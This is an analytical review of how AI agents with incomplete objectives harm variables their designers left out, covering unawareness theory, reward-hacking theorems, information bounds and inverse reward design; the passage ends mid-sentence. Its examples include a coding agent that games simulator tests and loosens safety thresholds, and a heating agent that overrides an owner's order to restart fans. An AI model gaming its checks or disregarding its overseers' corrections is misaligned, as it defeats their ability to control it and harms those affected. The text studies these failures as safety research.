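# Restricting AI agents or completing their objectives when designers do not know what they left out

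## Incomplete objectives and what designers do not know they left out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to raise a score. Its designers decide what the score measures, but they rarely include everything they care about, and a capable agent can raise its score at the expense of whatever they left out. AI safety researchers study this as the problem of incomplete objectives. Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which routinely omit contingencies.

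Suppose the owners of an office building put a software agent in charge of heating and ventilation, and tell it to keep the energy bill low and the offices at 20 degrees. That instruction is the agent's proxy objective, the objective it actually has, which captures only part of what the owners want. The basement holds an archive of paper records that needs dry air, but nobody told the agent about it. Humidity in the archive is therefore an omitted variable, something the designers care about that the proxy objective does not contain. The agent discovers that shutting off the basement fans saves money, and the records grow mould while the bill falls and the offices stay warm.

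The damage required both a gap in the objective and an agent that controlled the fans. An agent's reach is the set of variables it can influence and how far it can move each one. A channel is a route by which an action affects a variable, and here the channel was the fans. Optimization pressure, which is how hard the agent searches for outcomes that score well, also matters. An agent that tried only a handful of thermostat settings might never have affected the basement.

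Designers can complete the objective by adding the omitted variable, either by hand or by having the agent learn it from people. They can also restrict what the agent can do or change, whatever its objective contains. At first glance, the owners must think of the archive before they can write it into the objective, whereas an agent confined to the office floors leaves the archive alone whether or not anyone remembers it exists. How much this difference matters depends on why the variable was missing.

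### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes designers knowingly leave a variable out because it is too hard or expensive to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a system that ranks videos, articles or posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for a proxy built on revenue and engagement quality. Because they know what they left out, they can monitor it by other means, as the owners of the building could send someone down to the archive once a month.

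In other cases the designers know which variable matters but not how much weight it deserves. The owners may be sure that damp harms the records but unsure whether each extra point of humidity costs them 100 euros or 500. If they think the two equally likely, and the damage grows in proportion to the humidity, they can write 300 euros per point into the objective and do as well on average as their knowledge allows. They can also use these probabilities to calculate how much learning the true figure would be worth to them.

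An unknown omission is an omitted variable that the designers have not thought of. For example, the owners may never have heard of the archive, or may never have considered that paper needs dry air. Because they have not thought of the variable, they cannot be unsure how much weight to give it.

People often make this last kind of omission, even about their own wishes. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that bore on a decision they knew well, then to tick the ones that applied on a master list of possible objectives. In the first study, 62 students considered the choice of a business school. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average, only 6.0 of which matched something they had written unprompted. Some 71 per cent had missed at least one of the objectives they later ranked in their top five. In the third study, 28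 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder along the way, and still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance and the ones they had listed 7.4.

To guard against students inattentively ticking whatever looked respectable, Bond and colleagues included a bogus objective (mentoring other employees) in the third study's ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were discriminating to some degree. A more serious limit is that the study could undercount omissions. It counted an omission only if the objective was on the master list or a student wrote it in, and the experimenters had compiled that list from their own brainstorming and from what students told them. Any objective that none of these people thought of was missing from the data. Students choosing internships are also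 not engineers writing objectives for software, so the figure of one half does not carry over to AI, though it does make it hard to believe that a careful team will think of everything.

An omission that one person doesn't know about may be known to someone else. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes two contractors bidding for a complex project with three cost items, a, b and c. The first contractor knows of a and b, prices them at 23 and 41, and estimates a total of 64. The second knows of b and c. If item c would cost the first contractor 16, its true cost is 80, and its estimate leaves out a fifth of that. Pooling the two contractors' knowledge would reveal c, but not a further item, d, that neither knows about. Pram and Schipper point out that the person who designs the bidding may also be unaware of something without realizing it. The hard cases for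 AI designers are items like d, which the whole team and everyone it thought to ask have missed.

### Why a probability distribution does not cover unknown omissions

Economists who study unawareness have given reasons to doubt that designers can deal with what they left out by putting a probability on having missed something. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception, whereas ordinary uncertainty is a lack of information. Under risk, a decision maker can conceive of every relevant contingency and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can conceive of them all but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, she cannot conceive of some contingencies at all, and a probability distribution can only cover contingencies that someone has already specified.

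Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, turned this into an impossibility result. The standard model of knowledge starts from a set S of possible states of the world and treats an event as a subset of S. Write K(E) for the event that a person knows E, and N(E) for the event that she is unaware of E. Schipper derives the result from four requirements that look hard to refuse:

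- Plausibility: a person who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU-introspection: nobody ever knows that she is unaware of some specific E.
- AU-reflection: a person who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- Necessitation: everybody knows S itself, the trivial event that holds in every state.

The proof takes one line, where ¬ stands for "not":

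N(E) ⊆ N(N(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(N(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

If the owner of the building is unaware of the archive in some state, then by AU-reflection she is also unaware of her unawareness. By plausibility, she therefore does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But by KU-introspection, she never knows of her unawareness, so "she does not know of her unawareness" is true in every state and is the trivial event S. By necessitation, she knows S. She would then both know and not know S, so no such state exists, and a person in this model is never unaware of anything.

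Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* uses an example to distinguish being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero, which many economists have suspected are the same. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under the first contract the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit, and under the second the seller does. Under the third the seller bears it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers either to the third, since she expects to pay the extra sum. To be indifferent between the second and the third, she would also have to give "no lawsuit" probability zero, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one. A buyer who misses the clauses and never thinks of lawsuits is indifferent among all three. In Schipper's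 framework, the probability of an event she cannot conceive of is undefined, and an observer could in principle use her choices to tell her apart from a buyer who is certain that no lawsuit will come.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) accepts the 1998 impossibility theorem as valid but denies that it is general enough to rule out every standard model. The paper then proves a new impossibility theorem from the assumption that whoever is aware of a conjunction is aware of each of its parts. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and suggests that two important ones violate this assumption, which would leave room for the standard model. The assumption seems safe enough for designers drawing up an objective, since someone who has in mind "the feed is varied and the community is well" has the community in mind. So the new theorem probably applies to them under this notion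 of awareness, though not under every notion.

*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) sets out conditions under which a person holds beliefs about how likely she is to discover consequences that she cannot now imagine, and assigns a utility to them even though they may not exist. On this view, a design team could estimate a 30 per cent chance that it had missed something serious. That estimate might persuade the team to be more cautious, by reducing the agent's reach or by delaying. But it helps very little in completing the objective, because it does not identify a variable that the team could add and protect.

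### A model of what happens to omitted variables

An omission may still be harmless, for example if nothing the agent does affects the archive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model to find out when an incomplete objective is bound to cause harm.

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each of which is a source of value to the human. Her utility U increases with every attribute. A feasibility constraint, G(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. G also increases with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a common resource. (The original calls this function C, but here C is the name of an attribute below.) Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The human gives the agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. From the starting state, the agent moves continuously through feasible states and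 pushes the proxy towards the highest value it can reach. The model includes no other assumptions about how the agent does this.

By Theorem 1, if such an agent's sequence of states settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has settled with some omitted attribute above its floor. Because G rises with every attribute, lowering that attribute a little frees some of the resource. The agent can spend this on an attribute that the proxy counts and raise its score, so it had not settled. The argument does not require the agent to be hostile to the omitted attribute, or even to represent it.

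The recommendation system gives this some numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let A stand for advertising revenue, B for engagement quality, C for content diversity and D for community well-being, and set utility equal to A + B + C + D. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and of space on the screen. The rest of the set-up is this text's own, as are all the figures worked out from it. No attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts at A = 2, B = 2, C = 6, D = 6, a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being and little revenue, worth 16 in all. The designers' proxy is A + B. They will discover later that they should have included C. They never discover D. (In the original the designers know about both and drop them because of the cost of measurement. The arithmetic is the same whichever kind of ignorance lies behind it.)

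| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| Best possible: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Late in the optimization: (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End: (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every step until the agent reaches the last row, where both omitted attributes are at their minimum, as Theorem 1 requires. If the agent raises A and B evenly and lowers C and D evenly, it passes through the other rows first, so users are better off for much of the way.

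Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is how much utility a small change in an attribute yields per unit of the resource it uses. In this example, an attribute with value x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, A has a sensitivity of 1/4 and D of 1/12, so moving resources from well-being to revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes have a sensitivity of 1/10. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity of revenue has fallen to 1/14 and that of well-being has risen to 1/2, so moving a small amount of resources to revenue loses seven times as much utility as it gains. The agent continues because the proxy does not count the loss of well-being.

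Theorem 1 alone does not establish that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may not even be suboptimal. Theorem 2 gives two conditions for harm. The first is compactness, which requires that for any utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. If compactness holds, then for every u, however low, and every proxy that omits an attribute, there is a minimum value low enough that fully optimizing the proxy brings utility down to u or below. Without compactness, this guarantee fails.

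The running example illustrates the proof, with u set at the starting value of 16. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least 16. That state is (7, 7, 1, 1), with a score of 14. If C and D could not fall below 1, the agent would have to stop there, and the world would be exactly as good as when it started. With a floor of 0, the agent can drain C and D further to gain a little more A and B, raising its score to a maximum of 14.14. No state worth at least 16 scores above 14, so an agent that optimizes completely will end in a state worth less than 16.

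Compactness fails, for example, in a world with two attributes that trade one for one, where A + B can be at most 10 and neither has a lower bound. If value is the sum of the two, an agent can raise A and lower B forever while keeping the sum at 10, so no value is lost, however extreme the state becomes. Harm requires that the trade get worse, either through diminishing returns or because each further unit of A requires giving up more of B.

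The theorem is strong because it holds for any method of optimization and any choice of J attributes, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. G rises with every attribute, so everything the human values competes for the same resource by construction. An agent has no reason to change an omitted variable that does not compete with its goals. The theorem also concerns optimization carried to its limit, and in the running example an agent that stopped at the right moment would deliver the full 20. Losses become unlimited only when floors can be arbitrarily low. The example keeps its floors at zero, so the designers lose 1.86 and can lose no more. It needs those floors because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Designers cannot check any of this for a variable they have not thought of, because they cannot say how far it might fall or whether the agent's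 work competes with it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in the same model that utility can improve if the agent keeps the omitted attributes unchanged, which corresponds to restriction, or if the human keeps revising the proxy, which corresponds to completion.

### Judging the remedies against no agent at all

Comparing the two remedies requires a standard of success. Much theoretical work measures an agent against the best performance possible. By that standard, a recommendation system that raised utility from 16 to 18 has failed by 2 points because the maximum is 20, although everyone is better off than before. The system that ends at 14.14 also falls short of 20, so by this standard the two systems differ only in degree. Restriction does worst by this standard because a restricted agent nearly always forgoes some gain.

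Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a different reference point in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their baseline is the value that results if the environment starts from its present state and nobody deploys the agent. Performance is detrimental if it falls below this baseline and beneficial if it exceeds it, even if a better agent could have done more. In the running example, the baseline is 16, assuming for simplicity that the feed would have stayed as it was without the agent.

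The baseline generally moves, because it counts the improvements people would go on making without the agent. Marklund and colleagues work through a toy world on a 48-by-48 grid in which the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state that people have already brought about, and about 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make. An agent that froze this world in its present state would therefore score about 4.1 and do real damage. This matters for any restriction that works by keeping things as they are.

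Falling below the baseline is not yet a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase has fallen below it. To measure how bad an outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that bears no relation to what the designer wants. Formally it is a random trajectory, independent of her preferences and drawn from the distribution that takes the shortest program to describe. Their illustration is the computer game *Minecraft*, in which a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. Fill the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air, and the city is gone. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

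V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

When η is 0, the test is only whether the agent did harm, and when η is 1, it is whether the agent undid everything that distinguishes the present world from an arbitrary one. If we assume, for illustration, that the orthogonal reference for the running example is the state with all four attributes at zero, the fall from 16 to 14.14 covers about 12 per cent of the distance to that state, which is a loss but far from a catastrophe.

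They prefer this second reference point to the worst possible outcome because the worst outcome is what a malicious agent would aim for. An agent with an incomplete objective does its damage as a by-product, just as people who clear a rainforest do great harm to its animals without setting out to hurt them. An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), used a related reference point, the best that an agent could achieve with no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. In its example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, the reference point is the grid as human operators run it today. The paper also argues that an objective which scores only outcomes would need an impractically large amount of information to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue.

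Designers with an unknown omission cannot fully apply the baseline test to their own agent. Both of the test's reference values are expectations over the designer's true preferences, including those she has not put into words. Marklund and colleagues assume that she could spell those preferences out given enough time, and treat her as uncertain until she does. An outside analyst can use the test under these assumptions. In the running example, the designers see A + B rise from 4 to 14.14. When they discover C and recheck the records using A + B + C, they find that this total has also risen, from 10 to 14.14, so the agent still looks like a success.

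## How much a designer must know to complete an objective

The designers of the recommendation system have now discovered content diversity, C, and can add it to the proxy. They still know nothing about community well-being, D. A pessimist about completion would expect this addition to fail, on four premises:

- An objective that still omits something is unsafe, however much the designers have added to it.
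- The designers would have to supply more information than they possibly can.
- The amount they would have to supply outruns their efforts as agents gain new tools.
- Nothing protects a variable unless the designers put it in the objective.

If all four are true, completion works only for designers who already know everything that is missing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls its version of this view the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, human objectives have many dimensions, and training compresses them into something as simple as a single score. Optimizing that score leads to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The survey treats this as inevitable.

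### Adding one missing variable out of two

An agent that fully optimizes A + B + C divides the budget of 100 equally among those three attributes. Each reaches 10/√3, or 5.77, and D falls to 0. True utility is 17.32, more than the 16 the system started with and the 14.14 it reached under the proxy A + B, so the designers have made users better off without learning about D.

Now suppose that community well-being matters three times as much as each of the other attributes, so that utility is A + B + C + 3D. The starting state is worth 2 + 2 + 6 + 18 = 28. The agent's proxy has not changed, so the agent ends in the same state as before, which is still worth 17.32 because D is 0 there. This time the agent has done serious harm by lowering utility from 28 to 17.32.

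The designers cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both they see A + B + C rise from 10 to 17.32. If w is the true weight of D, the starting state is worth 10 + 6w, so the agent does harm whenever w is above 1.22. Under the proxy A + B, it did harm whenever w was above 0.69. Adding C therefore makes the system safe for a wider range of weights, but the designers cannot check whether the true weight is in that range.

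Adding C to the proxy can also hurt D. Suppose the designers stop an agent with the proxy A + B once A and B have each reached 5.77. If it has drained C and D evenly, both are still at 4.08. An agent with the proxy A + B + C also ends with A and B at 5.77, but it has taken everything from D to keep C up. Each variable that designers protect leaves the agent fewer variables to take resources from, so it takes more from those still missing from the proxy.

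*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a general result that supports the pessimist. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. When an agent may choose among all possible policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, such as a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true objective does. The paper concludes that designers have to limit which policies the agent can choose, control how hard it optimizes, or stop relying on reward functions. But the result shows only that some harmful change of policy exists, and an agent may never make it. For example, A + B + C is hackable, yet when w is 1, an agent that fully optimizes it still raises the true score above where it started.

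Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which improving an incomplete proxy is guaranteed to improve true utility near the current state. They assume the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to gain something included in the proxy. The human ranks the attributes by their sensitivity in the current state and puts the highest few in the proxy. Theorem 3 of the paper shows that any efficient increase in the proxy near that state then also increases true utility. The ranking changes with the state, so the human has to revise the proxy before the agent moves too far.

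In the running example with w = 1, A and B start out three times as sensitive as C and D, so the crude proxy A + B is the right one to begin with. With w = 3, D is as sensitive as A and B, so a proxy with room for three attributes should contain A, B and D, but the designers added C instead of D. A human can therefore leave attributes out of the proxy, but she has to know that they matter less at the moment than the ones she includes. The human in this model can make that comparison because she knows her whole utility function and only lacks a way to convey all of it, whereas designers who don't know what they left out can't make it.

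### How many bits a safe objective needs

Even designers who knew everything they wanted might have too much to convey. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a preprint with no sign of peer review, describes a coding agent for an electricity grid whose objective rewards few outages and good results on simulation tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by modifying the simulator. The designers could patch either failure once they had identified it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

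They turn this into a theorem about information. A true reward function r\* gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy r̂, learns how its environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the true value of the result is to be at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The symbols have the following meanings:

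- I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Designers who convey their wishes in a message of fixed length must send at least this many bits.
- V† is the safety threshold, below which performance counts as catastrophic.
- V̄ is the average true value that the agent would achieve by optimizing the best reward function that contains no information about the designers' wishes or the environment. σ̄ is the standard deviation of that value. V̄ + σ̄/2 serves as a reference value.
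- p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.
- KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures in bits how far a chance of p is from a chance of q.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy example. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe and is randomly assigned one of, say, a million labels. One label is then drawn at random, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The designers must write the proxy before they know which label was drawn. The agent learns the label before it acts, then picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. The designers therefore need the top-ranked attainable outcome to be safe for most labels.

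If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one for a single label takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Picking a safe one half the time takes at least 2.33 bits. Because the outcomes are independent, information about one label doesn't help with the next, so the designers must provide this much information for each of the million labels.

In the theorem, a safety threshold of 0.5 and a reference value of 0.01 give a KL factor of 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If it is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes. Lowering the reference value a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the KL factor only to 5.6 bits, so attainability matters far more in this range.

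Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total for the coding agent. In this example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and they suppose that specifying one might take terabytes. The designers would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, so specifying the plan might take millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate seems hasty. The formula counts the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far less than the information needed to describe that outcome in full. If one record in a hundred is safe, seven bits are enough, however long the records are. The information needed reaches a terabyte only if safe records are rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They might be that rare if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since nearly all strings are noise, but Marklund and colleagues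 do not estimate what share of outcomes is safe.

### Whether designers can supply that much

Developers often train language models on preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of tens of millions of pairs. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so 50 million pairs would convey at most 50 million bits. That is over 20 times the smaller bound of 2.33 million bits, but about 2 per cent of the larger one.

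The true information content is probably lower, because language models guided by human preferences checked and annotated the large-scale part of this collection without human verifiers. Labels that a model derives from a smaller set of human judgements can't contain more information about people's wishes than those judgements and the model's training provided.

Some developers also write a constitution, a document of principles that they train a model to follow. A 25,000-word constitution would have about 150,000 characters, or 1.2 million bits as plain text and much less after compression. On its own, it would fall short of even the smaller bound.

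The bound is achievable if attainability is one in a million. At one in a billion, the bound is 290 megabytes, which is more than preference data supply today but not an unreasonable amount to collect. Nobody has measured attainability for a real system. Meeting the bound also guarantees very little, because it concerns only the amount of information, not what the information is about. For example, fifty million judgements about the tone of a chatbot's answers would not teach an agent to keep an archive dry.

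One objection to the theorem is that values generalize. The theorem treats the reward of each outcome as independent of all the others, so an agent that learns that one flood in the archive is bad learns nothing about a flood a centimetre deeper. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove an extension in which outcomes fall into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The formula is the same, except that p_att now refers to the most attainable cell, and an agent may have many ways to reach a cell.

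They argue that this is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes are probably attainable under similar conditions. In the extreme case, a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome and the bound stays at 2.33 million bits.

At the opposite extreme, suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63 per cent, and the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7.

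The second picture seems more accurate for something like a dry archive. An agent could hardly reproduce one exact history of weather, fan speeds and humidity readings, but in almost any building it could find some way to keep the air dry. With a bound of 3.7 bits, the theorem no longer rules out that such a short message would be enough, but it doesn't prove that it would be.

Generalization makes it easier to explain a variable that the designers know about, but it doesn't help with a variable in a cell they have never considered, because cells in this model are independent. The theorems also assume a very capable agent whose objective is fixed before it starts learning about its environment. Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy with very little information can be useful to a sufficiently limited agent, and they expect that learning preferences during operation would make the designers'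 task easier.

### What happens as agents gain tools

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that designers fall further behind as they give agents more tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The paper is also a preprint with no sign of peer review, and it reports no experiments.

In the model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. If a covered dimension has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent behaves as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. For an uncovered dimension, it behaves as if the weight were (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real objective, which the agent may have partly learned in training.

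Wang and Huang divide this effective weight by the true weight to get a dimension's distortion index. When the index is above 1, the agent puts too much effort into that dimension, at least if all dimensions respond to effort in the same way. For example, if raters reward pleasant answers more than the designers would, the agent will flatter its users. Uncovered dimensions all have an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never gives these dimensions more effort than the best allocation would, and that its overall result is worse than the best possible, though it may still be better than the no-agent baseline.

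The argument about tools needs a further axiom, which they call combinatorial interaction. With T tools, the number of quality dimensions satisfies

N(T) ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

Each tool adds at least one dimension, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tools, and a fraction α of them add another, such as whether the output of one tool is suitable input for the other. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of dimensions that it covers must shrink towards zero. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the designers evaluate five dimensions for every tool:

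| Tools | Dimensions (at least) | Dimensions evaluated | Coverage (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 85 | 85 | 100% |
| 50 | 662.5 | 250 | 38% |
| 200 | 10,150 | 1,000 | 10% |

The decline depends on the axiom. With α at 0.01, the same effort could cover the minimum number of dimensions for up to 801 tools. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by noting that the number of communication channels between software modules grows with the square of the number of modules. They also argue that α cannot be zero, because agents with many tools would then have no advantage over agents with one.

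But assuming that a constant fraction of pairs interact is much stronger than assuming that some pairs do. Suppose each tool interacts with six others, however many tools there are. The tools are still useful in combination, but there are only 3T interacting pairs and 4T dimensions, so five evaluations per tool cover everything at any scale. Software engineers often aim for this kind of structure, although an agent that can combine its tools freely may not keep to it.

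The percentages also depend on how an analyst divides quality into dimensions. Wang and Huang admit that this division is subjective and claim only that the agent neglects some dimensions whenever K is below N. They propose testing the tool argument by giving the same model more tools and checking whether quality falls on dimensions that nobody evaluates.

Instead of evaluating dimensions one by one, a designer could have a single model judge the agent's whole performance. Wang and Huang reject this because such a judge outputs one score and therefore, they argue, covers one dimension. But the number of outputs is a poor way to measure coverage, which depends on whether the score drops when the agent neglects something. In the running example with equal weights, A + B + C + D is also a single score, and an agent that maximizes it reaches the best possible state.

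### What protects a variable that nobody mentions

The owners of the office building might add a limit on damp in the ground-floor offices, only for their staff's comfort. If the basement fans also dry the ground floor, the agent has to keep them running, and the archive survives even though nobody thought of it. Wang and Huang note that an uncovered dimension can benefit from effort the agent puts into a correlated one. The archive loses this protection if the agent finds a cheaper way to dry the offices and turns off the fans.

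An agent may also have absorbed some concern for the missing variable, which λ represents. The running example fits Wang and Huang's model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100. The evaluation covers A, B and C with the correct weights but omits D, which has a true weight of 3. As λ approaches 1, the agent follows only the evaluation, D falls towards 0, and the result is again 17.32. With λ at 0.5, the agent brings A, B and C to 4.36 each and D to 6.55. That state is worth 32.7, compared with 28 at the start and a maximum of 34.6.

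The result stays above 28 as long as λ is below about 0.74, so the agent needs to give D only about a quarter of its proper weight. The designers need not have heard of D. If real agents are like this, completing an objective does not depend entirely on what designers know.

However, the model applies the same λ to every dimension. A real agent might have learned to care a lot about users' privacy and not at all about old paper. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, but designers can make that comparison only on dimensions they have thought to measure.

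How much designers need to tell an agent depends heavily on what it already shares with them. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a human and an AI that exchange messages until they probably agree, within a small margin, on how well a task is going. It cites an earlier result that if both start from the same prior beliefs, the number of messages depends only on how close and how reliable the agreement must be. For a margin of 0.1 and a 10 per cent risk of failure, they need on the order of 1,000 messages.

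Without shared priors, Nayebi's bound also includes the number of possible states of the task. A task with 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion states. Even in this harder case, the framework assumes that both parties know every possible state from the start, though they may disagree about probabilities. It therefore doesn't cover omissions that designers are unaware of.

Language models do seem to start with a great deal in common with people, because the first stage of their training, called pre-training, uses enormous amounts of human writing. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much more information a model needs after pre-training to do a task well. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights.

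A program of 4,358 bits brought one pre-trained model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent on a test of school mathematics. Without a program, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A smaller model, Olmo3-7B, could reach 67.6 per cent after pre-training, but no more than 1.1 per cent with random weights. Programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes were enough for every model to reach its best score at following instructions.

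If pre-training does the same for values, an agent would learn most of what it knows about people's wishes from text that its designers never wrote. Marklund and colleagues' theorem would still apply, but the text would have to count as part of the message. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that their models trained on terabytes of text. In raw size, that is far more than 290 megabytes.

The experiments support this only indirectly. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and to avoid confusion with AI safety, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of "adapting" models instead of aligning them. They measured what models can do when a program directs them to a task. A model might be able to explain that damp ruins paper and still switch off the fans, because its objective gives that knowledge no weight.

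The figure of 4,358 bits also excludes the work of finding the program. The researchers had training examples with correct answers, tried many settings, and counted only the length of the resulting programs. There may be an equally short message that would make a model look after the archive, but owners who have never heard of the archive would not know to search for that message and could not test whether it had worked.

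## Methods for finding omitted variables, and what they miss

Owners who don't know about the archive can still look for what they left out. They can build an agent that becomes cautious in unfamiliar situations, study how people do the job, wait for complaints, interview the staff or consult a language model. Each method depends on a source of information, such as a sensor, a list of candidate variables or a person who notices the damage, and will miss any omission that the source doesn't reveal.

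### Agents that are unsure of their objective

Some early proposals had the agent treat its objective as evidence of what the designers want, not as a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a robot that has to cross some terrain to reach a target. Its designer wrote the reward function with only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot then encounters lava.

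The method works out how probable each possible true reward function is, given that the designer chose this proxy for the training world. Because that world contains no lava, the proxy produces the same behaviour there whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The choice of proxy therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. If it plans for the bad possibilities, it will go around the lava.

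This comes close to handling an unknown omission, since the designer never has to think of lava. But the robot must be able to distinguish lava from dirt and grass. If the heating agent had a humidity sensor in the basement that read between 40 and 50 per cent throughout training, it could become cautious when the reading reached 80. Without the sensor, it could not tell a damp basement from a dry one.

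The method can also lead to a wrong conclusion when designers leave an objective unchanged. If the fans had been off for part of the training period and the owners hadn't noticed the mould, the method would have treated their unchanged objective as evidence that damp doesn't matter. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, add two practical objections. The algorithm does not scale to large, complex settings, as its inventors acknowledged, and anyone who changes the reward function of a system already in use has to test the system extensively again.

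Assistance games extend the same idea to an agent that works alongside a person. The agent doesn't know her reward function, so it treats what she does, including any attempt to switch it off, as information about what she wants. Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this can fail if the agent's hypotheses exclude her true reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for these games.)

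Suppose the heating agent considers only two hypotheses: the owners care a lot about the energy bill, or they care a little. Keeping the fans off is worth 10 under the first and 4 under the second. An owner's order to turn the fans back on may shift the agent's probabilities towards the second hypothesis, but any weighted average of 10 and 4 is positive. The agent therefore concludes that the owner has made a mistake and leaves the fans off. Its uncertainty doesn't prevent this error because both hypotheses omit the archive.

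Researchers have since worked on ways to locate a gap in the objective and ask a person about it.

### Gaps in what people demonstrate

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations alone can't show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or couldn't attend to everything at once.

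In their model, a feature φ_i is a measurable aspect of the robot's path τ, such as its distance from the laptop. Each feature has a true weight θ_i, and β_i measures how consistently the person attended to it. The probability that she demonstrates a given path is

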